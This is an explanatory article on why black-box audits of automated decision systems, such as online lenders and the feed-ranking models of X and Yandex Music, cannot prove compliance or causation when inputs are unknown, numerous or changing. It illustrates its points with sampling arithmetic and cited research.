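# The limits of black-box audits of AI decisions when inputs are unknown or undisclosed

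## What a black-box audit is and what it may try to show

A black-box audit examines an automated decision system by submitting cases to it and reading the answers, without access to its internal workings. Banks use such systems to approve or refuse loans, shops to set prices, and social networks to choose what appears in a feed. The people affected rarely learn how the software reached its answer. Regulators, researchers and journalists who want to check it often cannot see this either, so submitting cases may be all they can do.

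In 2021 the Wall Street Journal set up 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos and find out what the app would recommend. Britain's advertising regulator built digital avatars to see whether children were being shown gambling adverts. Accounts created to observe how a system treats them are called test accounts or "sock puppets". *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, cites both cases and classes such work as "empirical" audits, which measure what a system does from its inputs and outputs. A governance audit is a review of the organisation's policies and paperwork, and a technical audit is a review of the data and code.

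### A lender with twenty features

Suppose a company makes small loans online using a decision system, which is software that takes data about a case and returns a decision, score, price or ranking. This system takes 20 yes/no facts about each applicant, called features, and returns "approve" or "refuse". Some features are simple, such as whether the applicant earns above a set amount, has missed a payment in the past year, or rents their home. Others are derived features, which the lender computes from other data, such as a guess from card spending about whether the applicant is about to move house. The set of all 2^20 (1,048,576) possible combinations of feature values is the system's feature space.

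The lender is the provider, the organisation that runs the system and controls access to it. It publishes a list of 12 features that it says the system uses. This disclosed list is accurate but omits eight features. The lender also runs a web page where anyone can fill in the 12 and get an answer at once. A query is one submitted case together with its answer. The software fills in the other eight features from whatever the lender holds on the account, the device or the person. These eight are unknown inputs for an auditor (anyone outside the provider who examines the system). They affect the decision, but the auditor cannot see, set or name them and does not know that there are eight.

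Someone who can only submit queries and read answers has black-box access. White-box access is the opposite extreme. For a machine-learning model, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take it to cover the model's learned parameters, its intermediate calculations and the freedom to retrain it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and the auditor who holds the parameters to someone who may also inspect every component. (The two papers disagree on policy: Casper and colleagues think black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur defend it as the minimum that every auditor should get.)

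Grey-box access, which lies between the extremes, is black-box access plus some further facts, such as the type of model or part of the feature list. People use these terms loosely. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) note in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* that "white-box" sometimes means that an auditor sees the raw score behind each decision but not the model's parameters.

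Strictly speaking, the lender's audit is slightly grey-box, because the 12 feature names are facts about the system's internals. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) criticizes much academic work for using the label "black-box" while assuming that the auditor knows the system's inputs. Its example is YouTube's recommender, which takes thousands of features, while sock-puppet audits use only a fraction of them. The paper also warns that the more facts an auditor relies on, the more ways a provider has to manipulate the audit.

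### Auditing, debugging and benchmark testing

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, made for the sake of accountability. Independence means that the assessors did not engineer the system, so a separate team inside the lender could qualify. In practice, outsiders with no contract are the ones who depend on black-box access. Birhane and colleagues found that these outsiders had too little information and were exposed to retaliation from the companies they study.

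The lender's engineers also feed cases to the system and look at the results, but they do so to debug it. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) describes this as a controlled feedback loop, in which developers adjust the inputs, watch the result and tune the system. The engineers know all 20 features and can run as many cases as they like. Many tools for explaining decisions assume the same freedom. LIME, a popular one, explains a decision by fitting a simpler model to the system's answers on similar cases, and it assumes an unlimited supply of queries. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) concludes that this largely confines LIME to designers inspecting their own models. An outsider who tried the same thing on the lender's web page might soon have their account blocked.

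Auditing also differs from benchmark testing, which counts how many cases a system gets right from a fixed set with known answers. The German Credit dataset, a standard benchmark for lending, describes 1,000 bank clients by 24 features and marks each as a good or bad risk. The lender's software could score well on those clients and still treat renters badly, because its remaining errors could fall mostly on renters. An audit checks a particular system against an expectation of how it should behave. Birhane and colleagues therefore left out of their survey abstract studies of fairness or performance, as well as studies of models that researchers had trained only to experiment on.

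By that standard, much research on auditing is not itself auditing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers so that they would know the systems' true behaviour, then measured how closely a simulated auditor could estimate it. Such work can show how well a method performs under controlled conditions, but not whether any actual lender has done wrong.

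### Four kinds of claim

Suppose the lender advertises that renters who earn above the set amount and have missed no payment will get their loan. An auditor who cares about renters might try to show that the lender has broken this promise at least once, that it never breaks it, how often renters fare worse than other people, or that renting caused a refusal. These claims need very different evidence, even though they sound similar.

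An audit may try to show that something has happened **at least once**, for example that the lender has refused a renter with a good income and a clean record. A single query that returns such a refusal proves it. Le Merrer and colleagues give the example of a flight-search site that claims to rank flights by price. One search that lists a more expensive flight above a cheaper one disproves the claim, and the auditor only has to show the search and its result. Another finding of this kind is an incoherent pair, meaning two cases that match on every permitted feature but receive different decisions.

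The auditor has to record exactly how the query ran. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) tested whether language models would reveal secrets planted in them. In one of 48 combinations of secret and model, sending the same prompts one at a time and in batches led to opposite verdicts. Le Merrer and colleagues also warn that a judge may refuse to consider an audit's result if the auditor used real people's data without the right to do so.

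**Never.** Here the claim is that the lender refuses no renter who meets the terms. No single query can prove this, and neither can a long run of kept promises. Cen and Alur write a requirement of this type as a limit on a maximum:

max ℓ(f(x), x) ≤ η, taken over every case x in a set S

In this formula, f is the decision system, ℓ measures the harm done in a case, and η is the most harm the rule allows. For the lender, ℓ can be 1 when it breaks its promise and 0 when it keeps it, with η set to 0. One bad case among a million raises the maximum from 0 to 1, and the auditor may see no sign of that case in the system's answers until they test it.

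The auditor must therefore first say which set S the claim covers, and then either test every case in S or use the system's structure to show that the bad case cannot occur. The second option requires inspecting the system's internals, or at least having reason to believe some facts about them. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum similarly said of machine-learning systems in general that the only way to know the output in all circumstances is to test all possible inputs, which it called obviously impossible in a real-world system.

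An auditor who stops before testing every input can make only a statistical claim, and may miss much of what a full test would find. Feng and Stiller recorded the models' answers to all 4,096 prompts in each test set and found 30 combinations of secret and model in which at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret. An auditor who tested 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would, on average, have missed every leak in 41% of those combinations.

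**How often.** The auditor may instead claim that the lender approves renters less often than other applicants, and by more than some tolerated margin. The difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions is the group gap, also known as the demographic parity gap. If the lender approves 62% of renters and 70% of everyone else, the gap is eight percentage points. The requirement now limits a difference between averages:

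|P(approve | renter) − P(approve | non-renter)| ≤ η

A sample can support this claim, though it cannot support "never", because one odd case in a million barely changes an average. But the sample has to resemble the people the claim is about. The 1,048,576 combinations are not equally common among real applicants, so a gap measured on made-up cases may be wider or narrower than the gap among people who apply. The auditor also needs to know which group each case belongs to, how large a gap the rule allows, and what risk of a wrong verdict is acceptable. Pitsiorlas and colleagues study nearly the same situation, in which an outside auditor queries a credit system one profile at a time and stops when there is enough evidence. Their verdicts apply to a fixed pool of cases, and when the true gap was near the legal limit, their auditor often ran out of queries before reaching a verdict.

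Someone must also decide whether to presume compliance when the evidence is thin. If the law presumes that the lender complies, the auditor carries the burden of proof, and Cen and Alur point out that the lender then benefits from handing over as little data as possible. The opposite presumption gives the lender a strong reason to disclose more. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of hiring software and calls for "statistically significant" results, but does not specify which presumption applies. The presumption matters because a test that fails to find a violation does not confirm compliance.

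Access to a model's internals helps an auditor estimate the gap between groups less than one might expect. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power improved the estimate more than access to the internals did. That access was decisive, however, for catching a provider that reported the answer to a different case from the one submitted.

**Which feature caused the decision.** Suppose the lender refuses a renter, and the auditor claims that renting was the reason. A group gap does not prove this, since renters may differ from other applicants in many other ways. The auditor needs a comparison in which only the answer about renting changes. Anti-discrimination groups have long tested nightclubs this way, sending people to the door who differ only in, say, skin colour. On the lender's web page, the auditor can change the answer about renting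 and keep the other 11 disclosed features fixed, but the eight unknown inputs may still vary.

Sometimes the auditor has no particular feature in mind and wants to know what drives the decisions. Le Merrer and colleagues distinguish this open-ended investigation from checking a fixed rule. The investigator collects many answers, builds a local imitation of the system and studies that. They cite SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, which favoured the airline's own flights by pushing competitors onto the second page of results. Such a study is good at identifying possible causes, but confirming them takes a controlled comparison, and most audits of online platforms do not get that far. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) observes that the great majority infer behaviour from outputs, which reveals effects but gives limited understanding of the mechanism. Even proof of a cause leaves the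 motive unproven, because black-box evidence cannot show what the developers intended, as Cen and Alur concede. Much of American law takes intent into account.

### The problem as stated in 2019

To test a case, an auditor has to know what it consists of. Le Merrer and Trédan raise this difficulty in a short passage on open problems in *The Bouncer Problem*. The paper is mainly about providers that give false reasons for their decisions, as a nightclub bouncer might, and about how seldom users would catch them, which it tests on the German Credit data. In the passage, they observe that people spend a great deal of time on services such as social networks, and that their activity keeps producing data that providers turn into features and then use to generate more features. Because users may not know all of these features, exhaustive testing becomes "even theoretically unreachable" unless providers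 release a complete and precise list of what their systems use.

This is a remark, not a theorem. Earlier in the paper, the two had proved that searching the whole input space would always expose a provider that hid its use of forbidden features, but added that modern systems have too many dimensions for anyone to carry out the search. German Credit has 24 features, while they cited a report of up to 893 behind the placement of adverts on Facebook. Without a list of the inputs, an auditor has the further problem of not knowing what the whole input space is.

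That passage combines three obstacles. The feature space may be too large to cover, and it grows as users generate more data. Some inputs that affect the decision are ones the auditor cannot see, set or name. And the provider may disclose only part of its feature list, so outsiders cannot tell how much is missing.

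## Testing every input when the feature list is complete

Suppose the lender publishes all 20 features, lets the auditor set each one, leaves the software unchanged during the audit and answers every query truthfully. It also publishes full lending terms that determine the right answer for every combination of features. The auditor can then mark each answer right or wrong, and the only remaining difficulty is the number of cases.

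At one query a second, an auditor could test all 1,048,576 combinations in about 12 days and would then know for certain whether the software ever departs from the terms. Each additional feature doubles the time, so testing 30 features would take about 34 years and testing 40 would take almost 35,000. Making queries a thousand times faster would only offset about ten more features.

Real features often have more than two possible values. If the lender replaced its yes/no question about income with a figure in 1,000 steps, the same 20 features would give about 524 million cases, and testing them all would take more than 16 years instead of 12 days.

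### Why the auditor cannot skip the last case

Feng and Stiller prove that an auditor who knows nothing about a system beyond its answers cannot reach certainty sooner by choosing queries cleverly. Their result concerns a known set of N inputs, each either good or bad, and a deterministic auditor, meaning one whose next query depends only on the answers so far. If the auditor's method must give the right verdict on every possible system, it must query all N inputs before declaring that none is bad.

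Suppose a lender's software always follows the terms, and an auditor declares it clean after 1,048,575 queries, with one case untested. A second lender's software is identical except that it gets that one case wrong. The auditor starts with the same query and receives the same answer, which leads to the same second query, and so on to the end. Both audits produce the same record, so the auditor wrongly declares the second lender's software clean too. The argument also applies if the auditor stops earlier.

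One bad answer is still enough to prove a violation, but ruling one out takes all N queries because the auditor has assumed nothing that ties one answer to another. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result for estimates of the group gap. In its setting, the provider can change its model after the audit as long as it keeps the answers it has already given. The paper proves that if the provider's type of model can fit any data, no way of choosing queries gives better protection than picking them at random.

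### What a random sample can miss

An auditor who cannot test everything can test a random sample and accept some risk of error. Suppose w of the N inputs are bad and the auditor draws B of them at random, without repeats. There are C(N, B) ways to choose B inputs from N, and C(N − w, B) of those choices contain no bad input. The chance of missing every bad input is therefore

P(miss) = C(N − w, B) / C(N, B)

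If the lender's software gets 100 of its 1,048,576 cases wrong and the auditor queries 10,000 cases at random, the auditor has about a 38% chance of missing all 100 errors. (As a rough check, each wrong case has a 99.046% chance of staying out of the sample, and 0.99046 to the power of 100 is about 0.38.) Cutting that risk to 5% takes about 31,000 queries. If only one case is wrong, it takes 996,148 queries, which is 95% of the feature space.

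Rare failures also account for most of the misses in Feng and Stiller's experiment with planted secrets. Of the 30 combinations of secret and model that leaked, 13 did so on seven prompts or fewer out of 4,096. A random sample of 256 prompts would be expected to miss 12.3 of the 30 combinations, and those 13 account for about 10.5 of the misses. Feng and Stiller also tried steering the sample towards the kinds of prompt that had already leaked. Steering found far more of the leaking prompts, typically 28% of them against an expected 6% for random choice. But it typically missed the leak altogether in 43% of combinations, which is no better than random choice, because steering can't begin until the sample includes a first leak.

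If n independent random draws all come back clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of all cases are bad. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because, if a share p of cases is bad, the chance of n clean draws is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. For the lender, 10,000 clean queries give an upper limit of 0.03%, which still allows more than 300 bad cases.

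The rule holds only if the auditor fixes n in advance and draws the cases independently, at random, from the population the claim is about. It does not apply if the auditor follows hunches or lets earlier answers guide later queries. If the auditor draws evenly from all 1,048,576 combinations, the rule limits the share of combinations that are bad, but 100 bad combinations could still describe one real applicant in twenty. The auditor must also be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, advises readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

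### Covering every pair or triple of values

To get more out of fewer queries, the auditor has to assume something about the software. Software testers often assume that a fault depends on only a few inputs at a time. In combinatorial testing, they pick a small set of tests in which every combination of values of any two inputs, or any three, appears at least once. Four tests cover all the pairs for three of the lender's features:

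| Test | Rents | New job | New phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two of the feature columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. If the software wrongly refuses everyone who rents and has a new job, test 4 exposes the error. But if it wrongly refuses only people who rent, have a new job and have a new phone, it passes all four tests.

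The savings grow quickly with the number of features. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) use 13 tests to cover every combination of values for any three of ten on/off settings. Testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024. They also report evidence that most failures depend on only a few values. In a NASA database system, 67% of failures depended on a single value, and 98% depended on three or fewer. No failure in the systems they examined needed more than six. They warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

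According to the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), Patel and colleagues use the method to look for discrimination. They generate a set of such tests, then change the protected attribute in each one and check whether the decision changes.

The NIST evidence comes from conventional software such as browsers, servers and medical devices. A machine-learning model may combine all its features at once, so there is less reason to expect its errors to depend on only two or three. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much pairwise testing misses in models that answer questions about pictures. They degraded the pictures and wording of 1,500 questions, for example with blurring and typos. They ran all 400 combinations for each question, so they knew which ones failed. The models answered some questions correctly under each kind of damage alone but failed under some combination. For two Qwen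 models, pairwise sets of 25 tests found only 53% and 57% of these questions, while random choice would have found about 43%.

The lender's 100 bad cases are well beyond what the method is guaranteed to find. If three particular values always triggered an error, whatever the other 17 were, the software would get 2^17, or 131,072, cases wrong. For the total to stay at 100, every trigger must involve at least 14 features. Combinatorial testing suits faults that affect a large part of the feature space, but random sampling would usually find those fairly soon too.

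### Assuming that a better application never does worse

In lending, a more natural assumption is that the decision rule is monotone, meaning that improving one feature, with the rest unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal.

Monotonicity can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. The lender's promise to approve renters who earn enough and have missed no payment fixes three features and leaves 17 free, so it covers 131,072 cases. Suppose the rule is monotone in all 17 and the auditor knows which value of each is worse for the applicant. The auditor can then submit one eligible renter with the worse value on every free feature. If the lender approves, it must also approve every other eligible renter, since they differ only by improvements, so one query proves that the lender never rejects an eligible renter.

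Testing only the weakest eligible applicant may prove nothing about the others if a stronger application can get a worse result. Suppose the software treats an application that looks too good as a sign of fraud. It could approve the weakest eligible renter for a loan and refuse the strongest, and the auditor would never see the refusal. Wan and Wang found that testing only the strongest damage left similar gaps when they gave two Qwen models questions damaged by typos and other changes. Among questions that passed every test of a single kind of damage and all 25 combinations at full strength, 14% for one model and 11% for the other still failed at some milder combination. Stronger damage did not simply add to the weaker damage in their tests, since a version with more typos could have them in different words.

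Monotonicity also helps much less if the auditor wants to work out the whole rule. *Learning Read-Once Functions Using Subcube Identity Queries* (2010) proves that this can take at least C(n, n/2) queries for n yes/no features (n even), even when the rule only adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. For 20 features, that is 184,756 queries. A lender using 20 features might approve anyone with more than ten favourable ones and refuse anyone with fewer. No applicant with exactly ten has all the favourable features of another, so the decision on one need not reveal the decision on any other.

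In credit scoring, monotonicity is at least a normal expectation. According to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), validation teams would reject a scorecard that rated people as safer for using more of their credit limit, and US supervisory guidance reinforces this. But an auditor cannot take the property for granted, because lenders have to build it in. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained credit-default models with and without the constraint on the same data to see how much it reduced performance.

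A model can break a monotonicity rule even when its training data follows it. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) give an example with five past loans, in which a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan. A decision tree that fits all five perfectly still offers someone with an income of $30,000 a "high" loan for a contract length of 9, but only a "medium" one for a length of 10. Sharma and Wehrheim then searched 90 trained models for such reversals. They built an imitation of each model, computed where the imitation broke the rule, and tried those cases on the original. They found reversals in 68 models. Ten of the 90 came from an algorithm set to enforce monotonicity, and two of those ten still broke it. Two methods based on random tests missed the violations in both models.

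An auditor could try to check monotonicity with queries before relying on it. Known tests need a number of queries that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries* that no test can do much better. But these tests only have to catch rules that are far from monotone. If "far" means that at least 1% of a rule's answers would have to change to make it monotone, that is at least 10,486 answers for a rule on 20 features, so a rule with 100 exceptions could pass.

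A sample of answers cannot prove that there are no exceptions. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) presents a method that analyses a model's decision trees directly and can prove, for specific classes of people, that the model does not discriminate. An auditor of the lender would need access to the model itself to attempt this.

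## Feature spaces that grow with users' data

So far the lender has kept the same 20 features throughout the audit. Social networks, shops and streaming services collect more data every time someone uses them, and people sometimes call their feature spaces "unbounded", which can mean three different things.

The feature space may be fixed but enormous. A provider with 300 yes/no features and no plans to add more has about 10^90 possible cases. An auditor could in principle test them all, so Feng and Stiller's proof that certainty requires every possible query still applies.

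The space may also gain features over time. If the lender adds one yes/no feature a month, the auditor's original 12-day test doubles in length each month. The first new feature adds 12 days of work, the second adds 24 and the third adds nearly 49, which is more than a month. From then on, the lender creates untested cases faster than the auditor can test them. These figures assume that adding a feature doesn't change the model's earlier answers, which is unlikely if the lender retrains the model.

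Finally, a system may take in the user's history directly, so that it has no fixed list of features in the usual sense. For example, it receives the videos someone watched, in order, rather than the number of cooking videos they watched last week. New data then makes the record longer or brings in new items, without adding a named feature that a provider could list.

### How clicks become features

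When someone watches a cooking video to the end, the app stores the event. The provider might turn such events into features by counting how often the user watches, likes, shares or skips videos on each of 20 topics, over the past hour, day, week, month and year, which makes 400 counters. From these it can compute further features, such as the share of viewing time spent on cooking, and use those to guess that the user is interested in kitchen equipment. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the ranking model that Twitter (now X) made public in 2023 took several thousand features describing users, authors, tweets and past engagement.

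Combining features makes the list grow even faster. The 893 features that Le Merrer and Trédan cite for Facebook adverts form 398,278 pairs and more than 118 million triples, and a provider could turn any of these into a new feature.

A longer list doesn't always mean more cases to test, though. If the lender adds the derived feature "rents and has a new phone", its list grows to 21, but there are still 1,048,576 possible cases, because the original 20 values determine the new one. The number of cases grows only when the lender draws on data outside the existing list, such as card spending.

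Some of that data may be about other people. *A Code-Level Audit of X* found programs in the 2025 version of X's code that sorted some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities of interest. X used the resulting similarity scores to find and rank posts, but the code does not show what each community stands for. Another program computed a reputation score for each account from the network of who follows whom. An auditor's test account could therefore get a different score while idle because other users had followed or unfollowed one another.

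### Systems that take in the history itself

Consider a recommender that takes in the last 50 items a user watched, from a catalogue of 1,000. Each of the 50 places can hold any of the 1,000 items, so there are

1,000^50 = 10^150

possible histories. If the auditor could assume that order makes no difference and that nobody watches anything twice, about 10^85 would remain, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80). If the system also records whether the user liked each item, the original figure rises to about 10^165.

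These numbers are finite because the example caps the length of the history and fixes the catalogue. Real systems usually cap the history too, but their catalogues keep growing, so their enormous feature spaces grow as well.

*Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes one such system that already works at scale, a recommender for the streaming service Yandex Music that uses no hand-engineered features. For each past listening event, it takes in the track, the artist, the track's length, how long the user played it, whether they liked it, and two facts about where the track played. In a live test on smart speakers, it replaced a collection of models that used hundreds of features, and the number of active users rose by 4.53%, which gives other companies a reason to build similar systems.

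A complete feature list, which Le Merrer and Trédan considered necessary for exhaustive testing, would not be enough here. Sona's list for each event has only seven entries, but an auditor who had it still could not test every history. The auditor would also learn little from it about what the system infers. A model trained on raw history can form its own equivalent of "interested in kitchen equipment", which would not appear on a feature list because nobody has named it.

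X has moved in the same direction. It published new recommendation code in January 2026 and updated it in May. In the documentation for the May release, X (2026) says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". Its ranking model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the language model Grok-1. The model takes in a user's past engagement, such as likes, replies and shares, along with the posts X might show next. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to take actions such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author. A formula then adds up these predictions, with a weight for each action.

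The guide *Hash-based embeddings* reproduces part of the model's input format, which includes code numbers for the user, the posts in the user's history and those posts' authors. *Ranking model*, a set of notes on the code, gives the default history length as 128 posts. Even if users had only a million posts to choose from, 10^768 histories would be possible.

But X's feed as a whole depends on many ordinary features. The May documentation lists the accounts and topics a user follows, the user's IP address, the language of each post and whether its author is verified. The component that finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow uses "user features" as well as the engagement history. An auditor who took the claim about hand-engineered features to mean that only past engagement mattered would therefore omit inputs that X lists in its own documentation.

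The published code may also differ from what X runs, since X described the model code in the January release as "example code". X released more code in August, which Slashdot reported would make the public code 10 to 15 times larger and include the weights for different signals.

More code does not necessarily make the system easier to understand. Wiedemann argues in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that X's newer code is less transparent than it seems. Earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a transformer now selects the posts. An auditor can easily spot a named feature that singles out one user in code, but if the model has learned the same preference from data, it is in the model's parameters and the auditor has to find it by testing.

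### Learning from an endless list of attributes

An auditor cannot test every input when the feature space keeps growing, but might still learn the rule a system follows. The computer scientist Avrim Blum studied a version of this problem in his infinite-attribute model. An attribute is something a case either has or lacks, such as having watched a particular video. There are infinitely many possible attributes, but each case has at most n, and the learner sees all the attributes the case has. For each case, the learner guesses the system's answer and then sees the real one, aiming to limit the number of wrong guesses.

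Suppose a video app shows gambling adverts to exactly those accounts that have watched three particular videos. The auditor knows the rule requires some set of videos, but not which ones or how many. Each account has watched 50 videos from an endless catalogue.

The auditor guesses "no advert" each time until an account gets one. The three decisive videos must be among that account's 50, so the auditor makes those 50 the shortlist. The usual way to learn such a rule is to start with every attribute and cross off the irrelevant ones, which is impossible when the list never ends. From then on, the auditor guesses "advert" only for accounts that have watched every shortlisted video. When another account gets an advert despite a guess of "no advert", the auditor crosses off every shortlisted video that the account has not watched. This removes at least one irrelevant video and never a decisive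 one.

Since the shortlist starts with 47 irrelevant videos, the auditor can make at most 48 wrong guesses, including the first. In general, if the rule requires r attributes, the limit is

n − r + 1

The size of the catalogue does not appear in the formula. An auditor who can create accounts with any chosen history can do even better. Starting from one account that gets the advert, the auditor builds 50 copies, each missing a different video. Three copies get no advert, and the videos missing from them are the three decisive ones. With 50 further queries, the auditor has therefore learned a rule that covers every possible history.

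This relies on strong assumptions. The rule must require a fixed set of attributes and nothing else, it must stay the same throughout, and every answer must be correct. A ranking model that weighs 128 past posts against one another is unlikely to follow such a simple rule. *A strong composition theorem for junta complexity* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2023) observes that for many tasks the vast majority of features are irrelevant, even in datasets with billions of them. This offers some hope, but an auditor would have to check whether it holds for a particular feed.

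The limit also applies only to the number of wrong guesses, not to the number of cases the auditor must examine. With a catalogue of a million videos, a test account that watched 50 at random would have about one chance in 8.5 trillion of seeing all three decisive ones. The auditor would almost certainly need to start from a real user who had received the advert.

Above all, the auditor must see every attribute that affects the decision. If the app shows the adverts only to people in Britain, and the auditor's records leave out location, two accounts with identical lists can get different answers. The auditor will keep guessing "advert" for people abroad who have watched the three videos, and will be wrong each time. The number of wrong guesses then has no limit, however short the list of videos. An attribute missing from the auditor's records can therefore rule out learning, even though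 growth alone does not.

### Systems that change during the audit

Even a correct result applies only to the version the auditor tested, which may soon be replaced. The *Sona Technical Report* states that Yandex Music delivers new model weights to its live service every 10 minutes. At one query a second, an auditor would get 600 answers from each version. If all 600 were clean, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.5%, and the next version would already be running. A 12-day test like the lender's would span about 1,750 versions.

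The values that X publishes also go out of date. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* notes that the August 2026 release cut the weight for a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.0. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows the releases, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" then rose from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in early December, with three other values in between. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, which discussed the 2023 release, observed that platforms tend to adjust their ranking weights often and that Twitter had already updated its published file once.

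Larger changes can overturn a finding. X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from paying "Blue" subscribers by four for people who followed them and by two for everyone else. *A Code-Level Audit of X* found that, by the 2025 release, those boosts had either been removed or remained only in code that no longer ran. Subscriber status was still an input to the ranking model, but its effect could not be determined from the code. An auditor who measured the advantage of paying in 2023 therefore could not assume it was the same in 2025.

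Academic publishing is slow by comparison. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, which suggested that turning on X's "For You" feed may shift people towards more conservative views. The paper appeared in February 2026, a month after X released code with an updated prediction model, so the experiment almost certainly tested an earlier model.

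A provider can also change the system during a study. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during research on the platform and political polarization in 2020, according to Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. The study's combined results may then match neither version of the system. If the lender's group gap is ten percentage points in the first half of an audit and two in the second, an auditor who sends equal numbers of queries in each half will report a gap of about six.

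The order of the queries can also create a false gap between groups. Suppose the lender approves 60% of renters and 60% of everyone else in the first week, then relaxes its rules and approves 70% of both groups in the second. An auditor who submits all the renters in the first week and everyone else in the second will find a gap of ten percentage points. Alternating between the groups avoids this error, although the results are still averages over two versions of the rules.

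To detect changes, the auditor can submit the same control cases every day. If the system normally gives the same answer to the same case, a different answer shows that something has changed. Identical answers are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a change that affects 1% of cases has about a 37% chance of missing all of 100 randomly chosen controls.

Controls are much harder to run on a feed, because using the account alters its history. X also filters out posts that a user has already seen, so the same account is bound to get different posts the second time. The auditor could create a new account with an identical history, but by then the available posts would have changed. Even two matched accounts tested at the same moment might receive different feeds, because X's 2025 code allows settings to differ between groups of users in the company's experiments.

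*A Code-Level Audit of X* recommends that platforms number their code releases to match the versions they run, so that auditors can date their findings. It also recommends that they disclose the settings used in each experiment. Without that information, an auditor can record when each query ran and which account sent it, but cannot be sure which version produced the response.

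## Unknown inputs and why a difference in outcomes does not identify its cause

Suppose an auditor submits two applications that match on every feature the lender discloses, except that one applicant rents, and the lender refuses only the renter. Renting might be the cause, but it is also possible that one of the eight unknown inputs differed, that the software changed between the two submissions, or that the first application affected how the software handled the second.

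In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) examined what an outsider in this position can prove. They mainly wanted to know how websites use the data they collect, such as whether Google uses a visitor's gender to choose adverts. Others had already run experiments on such questions, designed mostly by intuition. Tschantz and colleagues started instead from a definition used in computer security, where the usual worry is that sensitive information will leak to people who should not have it.

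### What it means to use an input

A system has noninterference if changing the sensitive input never changes what the observer sees. For the lender, the sensitive input might be whether the applicant rents, and the observer sees the decisions. If changing the input can change what the observer sees, the system has interference, or in plain words, it uses the input. The formal definition compares whole sequences of inputs:

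if L(i) = L(j), then L(q(i)) = L(q(j)), for all input sequences i and j

Here q is the system, q(i) is the sequence of outputs it returns for i, and L removes the sensitive part of a sequence. Two series of applications that differ only in the answers about renting must therefore get the same decisions.

The definition covers sequences because a system may have a memory. A lender could ignore the fact that someone rents when deciding their first application, but store it and count it against them in the second. An auditor who looked at each application separately would miss this.

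To prove that the lender uses the answer about renting, the auditor would have to submit one series of applications, return the lender to its starting state, and then submit the other series. Software developers can do this by restarting their program in a clean environment. An outside auditor cannot erase what the lender stored during the first series, so they can test only one of the two series from the same starting state.

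### Two systems with the same record

Tschantz and colleagues call an analysis sound if its positive reports are never false, so an analysis that never reports anything is sound but useless. They prove in Theorem 1 that no black-box analysis that ever reports the use of an input is sound.

Suppose the auditor submits four applications, alternating between renters and non-renters and starting with a renter. The lender refuses both renters and approves both non-renters, so the auditor reports that the lender uses the answer about renting. A second lender's software ignores the applications and follows a fixed list: refuse, approve, refuse, approve. The decisions are the same, so the auditor must make the same report, but this time it is false. A longer audit would not rule this out, because the list could be longer too.

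Real lenders are unlikely to work from such a list, but more ordinary causes can have the same effect. For example, a lender that stops approving loans once the day's budget runs out will refuse some people for reasons unrelated to their answers.

By Theorem 2, the same limit applies to reports that a system does not use an input. Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 applications, sees no sign that renting matters, and reports that the lender ignores it. A second lender's software gives the same 1,000 decisions on the same applications, but it would have decided the first application differently if the applicant had given the other answer about renting. The auditor cannot go back and replace the first application, so the two records match. The same record leads to the same report, which is false for the second lender.

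This theorem applies only if the sensitive input has at least two possible values and the observer can see at least two different outputs. Otherwise the input could never make a visible difference. The lender meets both conditions, since applicants either rent or do not, and it either approves or refuses them.

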